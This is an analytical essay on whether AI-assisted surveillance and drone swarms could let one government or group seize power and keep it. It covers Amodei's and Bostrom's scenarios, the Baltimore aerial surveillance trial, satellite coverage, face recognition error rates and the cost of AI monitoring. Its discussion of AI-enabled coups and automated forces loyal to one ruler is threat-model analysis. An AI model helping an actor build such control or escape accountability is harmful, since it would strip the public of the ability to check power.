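# Surveillance and military drones as means of global security control, and whether they could entrench a single authority

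## The claim and its terms

Surveillance is the systematic observation of people, places or communications, most often by a government that wants to know or influence what people do. Military drones are aircraft with no crew on board; some carry only cameras and other sensors, and others also carry weapons. Whoever controls both can see what happens in a distant place and use force there without sending soldiers. Artificial intelligence (AI) has increased both abilities, because software can go through far more footage, phone data and satellite pictures than human analysts could, and can do some of the flying and aiming.

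The political question is whether such tools could let one government, group or person take power and never lose it. A *single authority* is a person, group, government or world body that no rival can overrule within its domain, which may be a country or the planet. A president could be a single authority only if they could safely ignore every court, parliament and general.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of an AI company, imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by AI and all directed by a stronger AI. He fears they could defeat any army and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around. He also imagines AI systems that break into computers everywhere and interpret what they find, well enough to list people who disagree with the government but have never said so. Autocrats today depend on people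 to carry out their orders, and people have limits. Amodei argues that machines would remove those limits, and that a country far ahead in AI could also subdue other countries. He concludes that this combination could lead to a global totalitarian dictatorship.

Much of this concerns machines that nobody had built when he wrote. Amodei grants that drone warfare is not yet fully autonomous, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expects the AI he has in mind, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", within a year or two. He also has interests in the matter. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that critics accuse his company, Anthropic, of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. All of this is a reason to check each part of his argument, though it doesn't refute him, and he includes AI companies among the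 actors to worry about.

Other writers defend the same tools as protection against catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if some invention let individuals kill millions, civilisation might survive only with extremely effective *preventive policing*. This means detecting and stopping a prohibited act before anyone carries it out, whereas ordinary policing mostly punishes afterwards. He concedes that a state that builds such a system, even if it keeps it on standby, has created "turnkey totalitarianism".

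### Watching and striking

*Persistent surveillance* is observation of a place or person continuous enough for an analyst to follow movements without gaps, including backwards in time through the recordings. Unlike a patrol, it lets police who learn of an attack at noon trace the attacker's car to the garage it left at nine, even though nobody had a reason to watch the garage then. One way to do this over a town is *wide-area motion imagery*, in which an aircraft takes high-resolution pictures of a whole district often enough for a person or a program to track individual vehicles and people from one picture to the next. Most imaging satellites pass over a place only briefly, so how closely they can monitor it depends on *revisit time*, the interval between two observations of the same spot by a satellite or a group of satellites. Hourly pictures will show a new building or an army camp, but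 they are too infrequent to follow a single car.

People command the flight and weapons of a *remotely piloted drone* from a distance, and a pilot on another continent may still choose every target. An *autonomous weapon system*, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself but fires only on a person's order does not meet this definition.

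A *swarm* consists of many drones that coordinate with one another. A thousand drones with a thousand pilots are only a large fleet. The difference matters politically because a ruler who wants to turn that fleet on a crowd needs a thousand willing pilots, while a swarm of autonomous weapons might require very few people.

### Entrenchment and lock-in

*Entrenchment* means making a holder of power harder to remove, to any degree. A favorable electoral map entrenches a party a little, and a widely feared secret police entrenches it much more. *Lock-in* is the extreme case, in which an authority or its purposes persist indefinitely and cannot change under pressure from inside or outside.

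Writers use "lock-in" in different senses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI gradually leads to disaster, follows social scientists who apply the term wherever sunk costs, routines or the need to coordinate make a choice difficult to reverse. Railway gauges would qualify. This weak sense of lock-in means the same as entrenchment, and a reader who confuses it with the strong sense will count too many cases as lock-in.

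In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that "lock-in", the strong sense, suggests a state nobody can leave, whereas some of the central cases involve rulers who could change their minds but never do. The term should cover both, because the effect on the people they rule is much the same. MacAskill also cares more about whether values last than about whether a particular regime does, and he acknowledges that no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker kinds of lasting influence. The weaker kinds may even lead to lock-in. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill suggests that a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one.

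Entrenchment and permanence still call for different evidence. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced the development and use of six AI systems in six countries, from number-plate readers in the United States to a policing platform in China. In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that support authoritarian practices, such as the use of administrative data for law enforcement and human checks that users neglect in practice. They chose the six partly because public documents existed, so the study shows that such features occur but not how common they are. The study is relevant to entrenchment, but six case studies of existing software can give little guidance on whether any of the governments could make itself permanent.

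### Six premises

Spelled out, the entrenchment argument runs as follows.

1. One authority can observe nearly all activity that matters.
2. It can pick out what matters at a bearable cost.
3. It can act quickly wherever it chooses.
4. It needs the cooperation of few people to do so.
5. It can deny equal tools to its rivals.
6. So equipped, it would keep its power and its purpose indefinitely.

Observing is different from picking out, since a state can have a perfect recording of a plotters' meeting and never find it. Short statements of the argument tend to merge the two. The "cost" in premise 2 includes mistakes as well as computers and salaries, because every false alarm sends someone to investigate the wrong person. "What matters" depends on the authority's purpose. A government afraid of a coup needs the conversations of a few hundred officers, while one that wants to stop any individual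 from making a pathogen needs to know what happens in every home. The second task is much harder, so evidence that a state can do the first is only weak evidence that it can do the second.

The argument departs most from the history of tyranny in premise 4. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters who can abandon or overthrow them, and that an automated army and police with total loyalty to one person would end this dependence. The same possibility underlies the idea of an *AI-enabled coup*, in which a small group seizes power using AI systems to do work that earlier coups needed human supporters to do. Amodei also means this by too few "fingers on the button", a phrase The Decoder highlighted.

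*Diffusion*, the spread of a technology to many holders, including rivals, rebels and criminals, counts against premise 5. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a drone swarm currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. They mean this as a danger to everyone, including rulers, who would also be targets if attack stays cheap and the drones are for sale. Premise 6 differs from the rest because it is a forecast of what happens over time. An authority might have every tool on the list and still fall to a quarrel over the succession, or stay in power but slowly lose interest in the goals it took power to pursue.

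The full conclusion requires all six premises, so a person can find each one plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. If someone thought each premise 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six hold would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and a 26 per cent chance of permanent world tyranny would still be terrifying.

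However, much of the concern may remain even if a premise is refuted. If premise 6 fails, a regime might still last decades longer than it otherwise would. Lock-in can also happen without surveillance. Forethought's essay describes a future dictatorship whose rulers have designed a population that never wishes to rebel, so they have no need to watch it.

### Three scales and two stages

How many of the premises must be true depends on how much an authority wants to control and whether it is seizing power or already holds it. The numbers in the table refer to the premises.

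| | Seizing power | Holding power |
|---|---|---|
| One country | Fast action at home (3), few helpers (4), a brief lead over domestic opponents (5) | Observation and selection at home (1, 2), fast action (3), few helpers (4), a lasting lead over domestic opponents (5) |
| Dominance over other states | Fast action abroad (3), a lead over foreign armed forces (5) | Observation and selection of foreign forces and arms programmes (1, 2), fast action abroad (3), a lasting lead over other states (5) |
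| The whole world | Fast action everywhere (3), a lead over all states at once (5), and few helpers (4) if a small group does it | Premises 1 to 5, everywhere |

Premise 6 joins the right-hand column whenever the claim is lock-in.

A coup may be over in days. Its leaders have to paralyse a capital and a chain of command, which they can do without a file on every citizen. Surveillance of the whole population becomes useful once they are in power. Many authorities instead win an election or inherit an office, and then make themselves hard to remove. Premise 4 is less pressing for them at first, because they already employ officials who are used to obeying.

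A state with a large and enthusiastic army can dominate other countries, so needing few helpers is useful for dominance abroad but not essential. The dominant state must, however, keep its lead over its rivals. A purely domestic regime can coexist with foreign states that have equal tools, provided they leave it alone. That condition becomes important if the regime is supposed to be permanent. Forethought's essay says that lock-in within one country could last indefinitely only if the country became the global hegemon or stably kept a share of world power.

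### The singleton

The standard term for a single authority at the scale of the world is "singleton", from Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, a short paper that a philosophy journal printed in 2006. Bostrom borrows the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applies it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". In his account, this agency can, among other things, prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

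The notion of a singleton is broader than "world government". Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, and even a moral code that everyone follows because everyone enforces it. A singleton may contain great variety and leave most decisions to its inhabitants, but all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. The drawback, in his view, is that a bad singleton would face no pressure from outside. Today, a badly run state may lose its people to emigration or its markets to competitors, or its citizens may take a better-run country as a model for revolt.

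Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He cites the long growth of political units from bands to nation states and international bodies, but this is thin support, given how many empires have broken up along the way. He thinks surveillance and lie detection might help a singleton to form, though cryptography might hinder one that relies on central control. He says only that a singleton might be perpetually stable, if technologies like surveillance and lie detection let it prevent internal challenges. So a singleton need not be a case of lock-in. Even a world republic that outlasted every threat to its constitution could let its voters change its purposes at each election.

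His two powers give a usable test, which four awkward cases help to sharpen.

A world body that controlled only nuclear inspection could enter any building on Earth, but it would lack the second power because it could not levy taxes or draw borders. Whether it had the first would depend on what happened when a large state expelled its inspectors. Bostrom mentions the option of letting a global institution keep its own nuclear arsenal as a buffer against cheating. Such a body might be a single authority over nuclear weapons, and would be alarming for that reason, but it would not be a singleton until it began using the arsenal to settle other questions.

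A hegemon with allies is harder to classify, because allies often do as they are told. Whether it counts as a singleton depends on whether it could stop an ally from refusing, leaving the alliance and arming itself, not on whether its allies usually comply. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become the de facto world government. Even that may not make it a singleton, since a far weaker state that can destroy a few of its cities remains an external threat. Bostrom describes an intermediate case, in which a superpower is so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. If its power extended only to emergencies, it would leave taxation and territory unchanged.

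Two states that jointly police the rest of the world are still two decision-makers, each the most dangerous threat the other faces, though they look like a single authority to everyone they police. According to the entry on the subject in the EA Forum, an online forum of the effective altruism movement, humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton. A partnership that either state can end does not guarantee this, but the two would form a single authority if they were bound permanently. Forethought's essay sketches a treaty that future AI systems would enforce, with all military and police machines in both countries built to obey its terms. Such a treaty would be the highest authority, above both governments.

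Last, a company might own the dominant satellite network. It could photograph any country or carry its messages, and it might decide a battle by cutting off service. But its staff, launch sites and bank accounts are in the territory of some state that can tax, license or seize it. Amodei similarly writes that AI companies mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". The satellite company controls a bottleneck but answers to a government, so it has neither of Bostrom's powers. It would come closer only by acquiring armed force that its home state could not defeat. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this possibility seriously for a company at the technological frontier, assuming that AI first speeds up industry enormously.

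## How much of the world can be watched at once

The argument that drones could entrench a single authority starts from the premise that this authority can observe nearly all activity that matters. Aircraft, satellites and ground devices each record a different part of that activity. They also differ in how much land they cover and whether their owner can use them in someone else's territory.

### Cameras over a city

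Most surveillance drones carry a camera that zooms in on one house or one car. *The Amazing ARGUS-IS Surveillance System* (Silicon Chip, 2014) compares this to looking through a drinking straw. If a car drives away while the operator keeps watching the house, the footage won't show where the car went. Wide-area motion imagery avoids this problem by continuously recording the whole district.

The best-known system is Gorgon Stare, which the US Air Force mounts on large drones. The first version entered service in March 2011 and covered 16 square kilometres, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site. An upgrade raised the area to as much as 100 square kilometres and added ARGUS-IS, a sensor that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA developed with BAE Systems.

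ARGUS-IS combines the images from 368 small cameras, each with 5 million pixels, into one picture of about 1.8 billion pixels. The cameras are split into four arrays that cover the gaps left by the chips' edges, which record nothing. When the picture covers 100 square kilometres, each pixel shows a square of ground 24 centimetres wide. A car takes up more than a hundred pixels and a person seen from above only a handful, which is enough to follow the person but not to recognise them.

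The technical article *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas* describes how computers on the aircraft then join the images from the separate cameras. The computers first correct the pixels for differences in brightness between cameras and reconstruct the colours. They use the strips where neighbouring images overlap to work out how the images fit together, which lets them hide the seams, even out the lighting and steady the video. Finally, they compress the pictures and send them to the ground, where users can also ask for live video of several spots at once.

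A program can follow a car more easily at a higher frame rate. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves 14 metres, or about three car lengths, in a second. With one picture a second, the program has to pick out the right car from several similar ones at that distance. A press article reposted on techyes.pages.dev says ARGUS-IS takes 12 pictures a second, which is fast enough for the car's position in each picture to overlap its position in the last. The article also puts the output at about 6 petabytes (6,000 terabytes) a day. It is a weak source, but 1.8 billion pixels of three bytes each would produce roughly that much data at 12 pictures a second.

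To track vehicles, a program compares consecutive pictures, marks whatever has moved and links the marks into a path. If someone kept the recording, an analyst can follow a car's path backwards from the moment of a crime. The path breaks where the car enters a tunnel or parks among similar cars under trees.

These systems have grown since. SNC, which makes Gorgon Stare, began modernising it in early 2021. *Gorgon Stare Benefits & Features* lists 8.1 billion pixels for its daylight cameras and 180 million for its infrared cameras, which also work at night. SNC claims that no other fielded system collects more. At the ground resolution of ARGUS-IS, 8.1 billion pixels would cover about 450 square kilometres. Another contractor, Cubic, sells *HiPER STARE*, software for storing, searching and replaying such recordings, including those made from space. Both descriptions are advertising, so they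 are better evidence of what armies can buy than of how well these products work.

### The Baltimore trial

The fullest public record of such a system in use comes from Baltimore, in the United States. In 2016 an Ohio company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, flew camera planes over the city for the police for several months before the public learned of it, and the outcry ended the flights. In December 2019 the police commissioner publicly announced a second attempt. The city's Board of Estimates approved it on 1 April 2020, and Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, paid for it after an initial request for $3,690,667. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit set out these facts in detail in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) because its ruling depended on them.

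Several planes were meant to photograph about 90 per cent of the city for about 12 hours a day, weather permitting. Each camera photographed roughly 32 square miles (83 square kilometres) every second. The contract limited the flights to daylight and the detail to one pixel per person or vehicle, though the technology did not require either limit. Between 15 and 25 contractors worked through the pictures when police asked about a murder or attempted murder, a shooting with injury, an armed robbery or a carjacking. They aimed to deliver a first briefing within 18 hours and a fuller report within 72. A report could include the paths of people and vehicles before and after the crime, the places they visited, and the paths of anyone they met. The company was to keep the pictures for 45 days.

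In practice the planes covered much less. According to RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small Improvements* (2021), the trial began in May with one plane, a second joined nearly two months later, and a third never took part. The Baltimore Police Department's *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* (2020) records four weeks in which bad weather and mechanical faults reduced flying.

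Only 96 of 778 crimes of the chosen kinds happened in view of a plane, according to the mid-term police figures in infonews.ca's *Baltimore Police releases report on aerial surveillance test*. A plane was flying during 181 of the 778, and analysts examined pictures for 81. Police had provisionally closed 17 of those 81 cases with an arrest (21 per cent), against 113 of the other 697 (16 per cent). At the lower rate, they would have closed 13 of the 81, so the difference is four cases and could easily be chance.

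RAND made a better comparison. It set aside crimes that police solved within a day, since those rarely need aerial pictures, and compared the remaining cases that had aerial evidence with similar ones that had none. Police cleared the cases with aerial evidence at a rate 7 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference. But the planes provided evidence on only 10 per cent of the crimes they were meant to help with, so RAND estimated that they may have helped solve 11 extra serious crimes in six months. If the whole initial request was spent, that is about $335,000 per extra crime solved. RAND called these findings preliminary and drew no conclusion about overall effectiveness, which would require a study of crime across the city because criminals might, for example, have waited until dark.

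The trial also tested whether rules restrain such a system. The Policing Project's *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research (AIR)*, by a centre at New York University's law school, found that police mostly followed the announced rules, with significant exceptions. They made requests that had no connection to a crime scene, and the company kept far more data, for far longer, than officials had told the public. It kept everything for the first three months. After that, it kept the whole day's pictures whenever there was a relevant request, as there was on most days. In one investigation, analysts monitored the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked her visitors.

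Public opinion is harder to judge. The University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation Research Program* describes a survey of 844 residents, but the survey's response rate was 5.2 per cent. The police received 63 complaints about the flights, 43 of them about noise, according to CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program*.

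A group of community advocates had sued before the planes took off. A federal district judge refused to stop the flights. He thought police could not follow anyone for days, because the pictures showed people only as dots and the planes did not fly at night. A panel of the appeals court agreed in November 2020, but the full court reversed that decision in June 2021 by eight votes to seven.

Chief Judge Gregory, writing for the majority, relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a long record of where someone's phone has been. He reasoned that the planes gave police a similar record for everybody who went outdoors. He thought the nightly gaps did not change this, since most people start and end the day at home and police could pick up a person's trail there the next morning. He also cited a study of 1.5 million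 people's phone locations, in which Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four random points were enough to identify 95 per cent of them. The majority concluded that police who accessed the data without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The dissenters faulted the majority for ignoring Baltimore's murder rate.

By then the flights were over. A new mayor who opposed them had taken office in December 2020, the police and the company had deleted all but 14.2 per cent of the pictures, and the city had ended the contract. When the judges asked whether the programme could restart, the city's lawyers replied, "Not under this Mayor." The programme had needed an outside funder, and an election could still end it, but a ruler who didn't depend on donors or voters would face neither limit.

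### How many aircraft the world would need

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. Watching all of it at once would take 1.49 million aircraft in the air if each covered 100 square kilometres, the published maximum for ARGUS-IS. Aircraft also need refuelling and maintenance. If each position requires four aircraft, with one on station while the others travel or stand in a hangar, the total is about 6 million.

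Most land has few people on it. Estimates of urban land vary with the definition, but 1 per cent of all land, or 1.49 million square kilometres, is a reasonable round figure. The table repeats the calculation for three footprints. The last is the estimate above for Gorgon Stare's newer cameras.

| Area per aircraft | All land: in the air | All land: total fleet | Urban land: in the air | Urban land: total fleet |
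|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 sq km | 9.3 million | 37 million | 93,000 | 373,000 |
| 100 sq km | 1.49 million | 6 million | 14,900 | 60,000 |
| 450 sq km | 331,000 | 1.3 million | 3,300 | 13,000 |

Sixty thousand aircraft is about twice the number of airliners in service worldwide. Better cameras could reduce the number needed further, and small, cheap aircraft might make even a large fleet affordable, so the obstacle is practical rather than physical. The table also leaves out clouds, tall buildings that block the view from the side, and air defences.

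A ruler who wants to keep control of one capital has a far easier task. If each aircraft can watch 100 square kilometres, covering Greater London's roughly 1,570 square kilometres takes 16 aircraft in the air and a total fleet of 64. A rich state could manage that today. Watching all outdoor movement at once is therefore much more plausible in one city than across the world, even without other sensors.

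### The view from orbit

Aircraft can circle over a district only if their owner controls the airspace or has permission to fly there, so a government relies mainly on satellites to observe a hostile country.

Satellites that photograph the ground in detail usually fly low, at around 500 kilometres. They circle the Earth in about 95 minutes and pass over the ground at 7 kilometres a second, so they cannot stay over one spot. A satellite 36,000 kilometres above the equator can, but a telescope that can resolve 30 centimetres from low orbit would resolve only about 20 metres from there, too coarse to show a car.

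The *swath* is the width of the strip that a satellite can photograph as it passes. A satellite with a 10-kilometre swath that crosses the equator in daylight about 15 times a day photographs about 150 of the equator's 40,000 kilometres each day, so it would need some 267 days to photograph all of it. If the satellite can tilt its camera to reach places 450 kilometres to either side, it can return to any chosen spot on the equator about every three days, which is its revisit time. But while it is photographing that spot, it isn't photographing the others within reach. A short revisit time therefore shows that a government can look at a few places often, but it is a much weaker guide to how much of the world the government observes.

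Ordinary cameras need daylight and a clear sky, and clouds hide roughly half of the land at any moment. Radar satellites send out microwaves and build a picture from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Their pictures are harder to interpret and are better suited to finding ships, vehicles and buildings than to recognising people.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the US government's spy satellites, is making the largest known effort to shorten revisit times. Since 2024 it has been launching what it calls a "proliferated architecture", a constellation of many small satellites in place of a few large ones. The constellation's core is Starshield, a government satellite from SpaceX, which won a $1.8 billion contract in 2021, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How NRO & NSA Are Modernizing SIGINT Infrastructure*. The fourteenth launch took place in June 2026, as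 Jamison reported in *NRO Sends Third 2026 Architecture Mission Into Orbit With NROL-179 Launch* (2026).

The exact number of satellites is secret. Edwards (2026), in *William Adkins*, quotes the agency's deputy head as saying that it has launched more than 200 satellites in recent years, many of them for this constellation, which made more than 400,000 "collections" in 2025. Some of the satellites take no pictures. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches intelligence-gathering satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office* (2026) lists relay satellites, which pass on data, as well as optical and radar satellites.

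Suppose, generously, that 200 of them were imaging satellites, spread evenly around the globe at an altitude of 500 kilometres, and that each could photograph anything within 450 kilometres of the point below it. At any moment about a quarter of the Earth's surface would be within reach, and a given spot would come within reach about every seven minutes. That is often enough to keep track of a naval base or a convoy on a desert road, but in a city a car can travel nearly six kilometres in seven minutes and be lost among thousands of others.

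Keeping every place within reach of a satellite at all times would take about 800 satellites, or closer to 1,000 because the circular areas they can reach have to overlap. Each satellite could photograph only a small part of its circle at once. If one picture covered 100 square kilometres, watching the Earth's whole surface continuously, including the oceans, would take about 5.1 million satellites. Watching only the land using aircraft with the same coverage would take 1.49 million in the air. Limiting the task to cities would reduce the number of satellites less than the number of aircraft, because satellites cannot stay over the cities.

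The 400,000 collections, about 1,100 a day, support the same conclusion. If each were a picture of 100 square kilometres with no overlap, the constellation would need nearly four years to photograph all land once. Larger pictures would shorten this but show less detail.

Radar might be able to follow vehicles without a continuous stream of photographs. The echo from a moving object returns at a slightly different frequency from the echo of the ground around it, so a radar can pick out moving vehicles over a large area. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed also shifts the frequency of echoes from the ground, which can hide a slow car. Even when the radar detects a car, it shows only a moving dot, which doesn't reveal who is driving and disappears when the car stops.

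The Pentagon has pursued tracking moving targets from space since at least the late 1990s. *U.S. Space Force Pins Hopes on Space-Based Radar Systems* (Defense Daily) reports that air force leaders now say they have the problem much more under control, without explaining why. In August 2025, the Space Force planned to launch its first satellites for tracking ground vehicles within a year (Albon, 2025, *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission*). By September 2026, it had set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space (Aviation Week, *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*).

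Much of the money, however, is for tracking aircraft. For fiscal year 2027, the Space Force requested more than $7 billion to buy satellites that track objects in the air and $1 billion for satellites that track vehicles on the ground, plus over $1 billion for research on ground tracking, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Requests More Than $8 Billion For Space-Based AMTI*. Aviation Week's *Space Force Expects Demonstrable AMTI Capability In Two Years* reports that the service expects a first regional aircraft-tracking capability within two years and delivery of the full constellation by 2028, though earlier plans in this field came to little.

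Governments can also buy data from companies. The US Space Force paid companies almost $124 million for data and services from space from 2023 to 2025, according to a figure from the US government's audit office reported in *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data* (Albon, 2026). A government without its own satellites can also buy from these companies if the seller and the seller's government agree.

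### Cameras, phones and number plates

Analysts could not identify anyone from the dots in images taken by Baltimore's surveillance planes. They followed a dot until it passed a street camera or number-plate reader, which supplied a face or a registration.

Fixed cameras are the most numerous of these sensors apart from phones. In 2019 the market research firm IHS Markit forecast that the world would have more than a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, over half of them in China. Even if each one covered 1,000 square metres and none overlapped, a billion cameras would cover a million square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of all land. The cameras are concentrated where people are, but a large share belong to shops, landlords and households, so an authority has to get access before using them.

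A number-plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, turns the plate into text and stores it with the time and place. These records show where a car was at certain times, but not its route between those points or who was driving. Police drones can provide close video of an incident within minutes of a call, but they view only a narrow area at a time, and the small battery-powered ones have to land after about half an hour.

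Phones come closest to continuous observation of individuals, because people carry them everywhere, including indoors. A phone network must track roughly where each phone is to connect calls. In the *Carpenter* case, police obtained 127 days of these location records, which placed the suspect within areas ranging from an eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Satellite positioning is far more precise. In an earlier case, a tracker that police had attached to a car located it to within 50 to 100 feet. Many apps collect satellite positions, and brokers sell them, sometimes to government agencies that have no warrant. The sellers may remove the names, but de Montjoye's result suggests that this offers little protection.

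Phones, cameras and aerial surveillance together can make it very hard to move around a rich city unrecorded. Someone who leaves their phone at home still passes cameras, and may appear as a dot in aerial footage even if they avoid the cameras. Coverage is weaker in the countryside and in poor countries, where there are fewer of these devices.

### Out of sight

Most of what a government might fear happens indoors. From the air, a meeting of conspirators appears as a few dots that enter a building and later leave. Analysts can infer who met whom, which is valuable to a ruler afraid of a coup, but not what they said. Someone who grows a pathogen in a spare room may make no unusual movements.

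Weather and vegetation hide activity too. Radar can get through cloud, and some longer wavelengths can partly penetrate a forest canopy, but radar images show less detail than a clear photograph. Night limits even the best aircraft. By SNC's figures, Gorgon Stare's daylight cameras have 45 times as many pixels as its infrared ones.

Much other information is already recorded, but other parties control it. Phone companies hold their customers' locations, foreign governments hold their own camera footage, and encryption can keep messages unreadable even to the company that carries them. A state can compel companies on its own territory to hand over their records. To get the same records for the whole planet, it would need the help of nearly two hundred governments or a way to break into their computers. Amodei's scenario assumes AI systems that can break into computers everywhere.

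## What AI makes of the recordings, at what cost and with what errors

Even if an authority obtained all these recordings, it would still have to find the few seconds that matter to it. The analysts in Baltimore knew when and where a crime had happened, but a government trying to discover a plot has no such starting point. The second premise of the entrenchment argument is that the government could still find those seconds at a bearable cost.

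### From a picture to a name

A program first has to find the people and vehicles in a picture. This step, *detection*, needs little enough computing power to run inside a camera, but it still misses small, dark or half-hidden figures.

*Identification* attaches a name to a number plate or a face. The program can simply look up a number plate in a register. It converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, designed to be similar for pictures of the same person. It then compares this list with those of stored portraits and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also wrongly flags more people.

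Face recognition works very well on good portraits. In a 2018 test by the US standards institute NIST, the best program failed in only 0.2 per cent of searches through photographs of about 12 million people. Recognising faces on the street is harder. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported its test of the live system that London's police use. At one typical setting, the system recognised 89 per cent of the people on a watchlist of 10,000 and wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. If each of London's nine million residents passed one such camera a day, the police would get about 1,500 false matches daily.

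*Re-identification* means recognising the same unnamed person on another camera, usually by clothes, build and gait. It fails when people change coats or dress alike, and the errors accumulate. If a program picks the right person 95 per cent of the time at each new camera, it has a 60 per cent chance of still following that person after ten cameras.

Software can then link the track to phone, bank and travel records that share an identifier, such as a phone or identity number. This is easy in a country where people must show an identity card for most purchases and journeys. The software identifies the wrong person when someone borrows a car or buys a used phone.

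### What the newer models add

Until a few years ago, engineers had to train a separate detector for each kind of object or behaviour a government wanted to find. *Vision-language models*, which process pictures and text together, have largely removed that step. An officer can type "man in a red jacket carrying a ladder" and get matching scenes, even from footage recorded before anyone thought to search for this. A language model can also transcribe phone calls, read a person's messages, compare them with the person's movements and write a short summary with a score. Officials can then rank people by score and decide how many to pursue.

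Yank-Jacobs (2026) argues in *The age of spying* that governments and companies have long collected more than they could interpret, and that AI can now interpret it. He thinks this changes what surveillance is, and borrows a distinction from Zoe Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, between surveillance, which tracks what people do, and spying, which works out what they intend. His examples include models that can tell where someone took a photograph, a 2018 system that predicted age, sex and smoking from pictures of the retina, and a working paper in which economists guessed the personality traits of almost 100,000 business graduates from their portraits.

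The evidence is stronger for guesses about smoking than for guesses about personality, because researchers can ask people whether they smoke and count the errors. They have no such simple check for personality, let alone for loyalty to a government. Guesses that are slightly better than chance across 100,000 people can be good enough for an economics paper and still be wrong about a great many of those people. So these examples are weak evidence that anyone could compile an accurate version of Amodei's list of people who disagree with the government but have never said so. Language models also sometimes invent details, and an official who reads only the summary won't notice.

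### The price of watching every camera

In March 2026, after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost to have an AI model look at pictures from every surveillance camera in the United States, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He assumed 100 million cameras, one picture from each every 10 seconds, 1,000 *tokens* per picture, and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. Tokens are the units of data by which AI companies charge.

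Patel's arithmetic is right. One picture every 10 seconds is about 3.15 million pictures a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315. For 100 million cameras that makes $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. His price of $0.10 per million tokens matches the September 2026 list price for input to GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as reported in *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models document physical work.

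How often the model looks makes an enormous difference.

| One picture every | Cost per camera per year | 100 million US cameras | One billion cameras worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | $53 | $5.3 billion | $53 billion |
| 10 seconds | $315 | $31.5 billion | $315 billion |
| Second | $3,154 | $315 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| Tenth of a second | $31,536 | $3.2 trillion | $32 trillion |

At one picture every 10 seconds, many people and cars would cross a camera's view unrecorded, because in that time a person walks about 14 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 139. One picture a second would catch most of them but cost ten times as much. A sensible operator would first use a simple motion detector to discard the pictures of empty corridors and parked cars, which are most of what most cameras show. If 2 per cent of the pictures remained, checking once a second would cost $6.3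 billion.

Patel's estimate covers only the model's input. GPT-6 Luna's output costs $0.50 per million tokens, so a 50-token description of each picture would raise his total by a quarter. A better model would raise it much more. At the $10 per million tokens that *RealityBench* lists for GPT-6 Astra, reading the same pictures would cost $3.2 trillion. Storing the last 30 days of pictures would cost only about $600 million a year, at 100 kilobytes a picture and two cents per gigabyte a month. The estimate also leaves out the work of connecting millions of privately owned cameras and the people who respond to what the model finds.

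Even so, human watching would cost far more. If one guard could follow 20 screens, watching 100 million cameras around the clock would take 21 million guards working 40-hour weeks. At $40,000 each, they would cost $840 billion a year, nearly 27 times Patel's estimate. His figure is about 0.1 per cent of US economic output, an amount the federal government could afford today.

It is less certain whether anyone could supply the computing. The plan needs about 26 quadrillion tokens a month, 20 times the 1.3 quadrillion a month that Google reported processing across its products in October 2025. Google's total has surely grown since, and a small model needs less computing per token than a large one. But *Our latest work*, a list of publications by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. A customer this large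 would probably push up the price of tokens.

A refusal by the leading companies might not help much. Patel expects that by 2028 a government could instead use open models, which anyone can download and run, because they would match the best models from a year earlier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. Labelling a camera feed is also much easier than the hardest tasks such models do.

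### Whether it will become ten times cheaper every year

Patel assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper each year, so the $30 billion cost would fall to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. He says that by 2030 watching the whole country would cost less than remodelling the White House.

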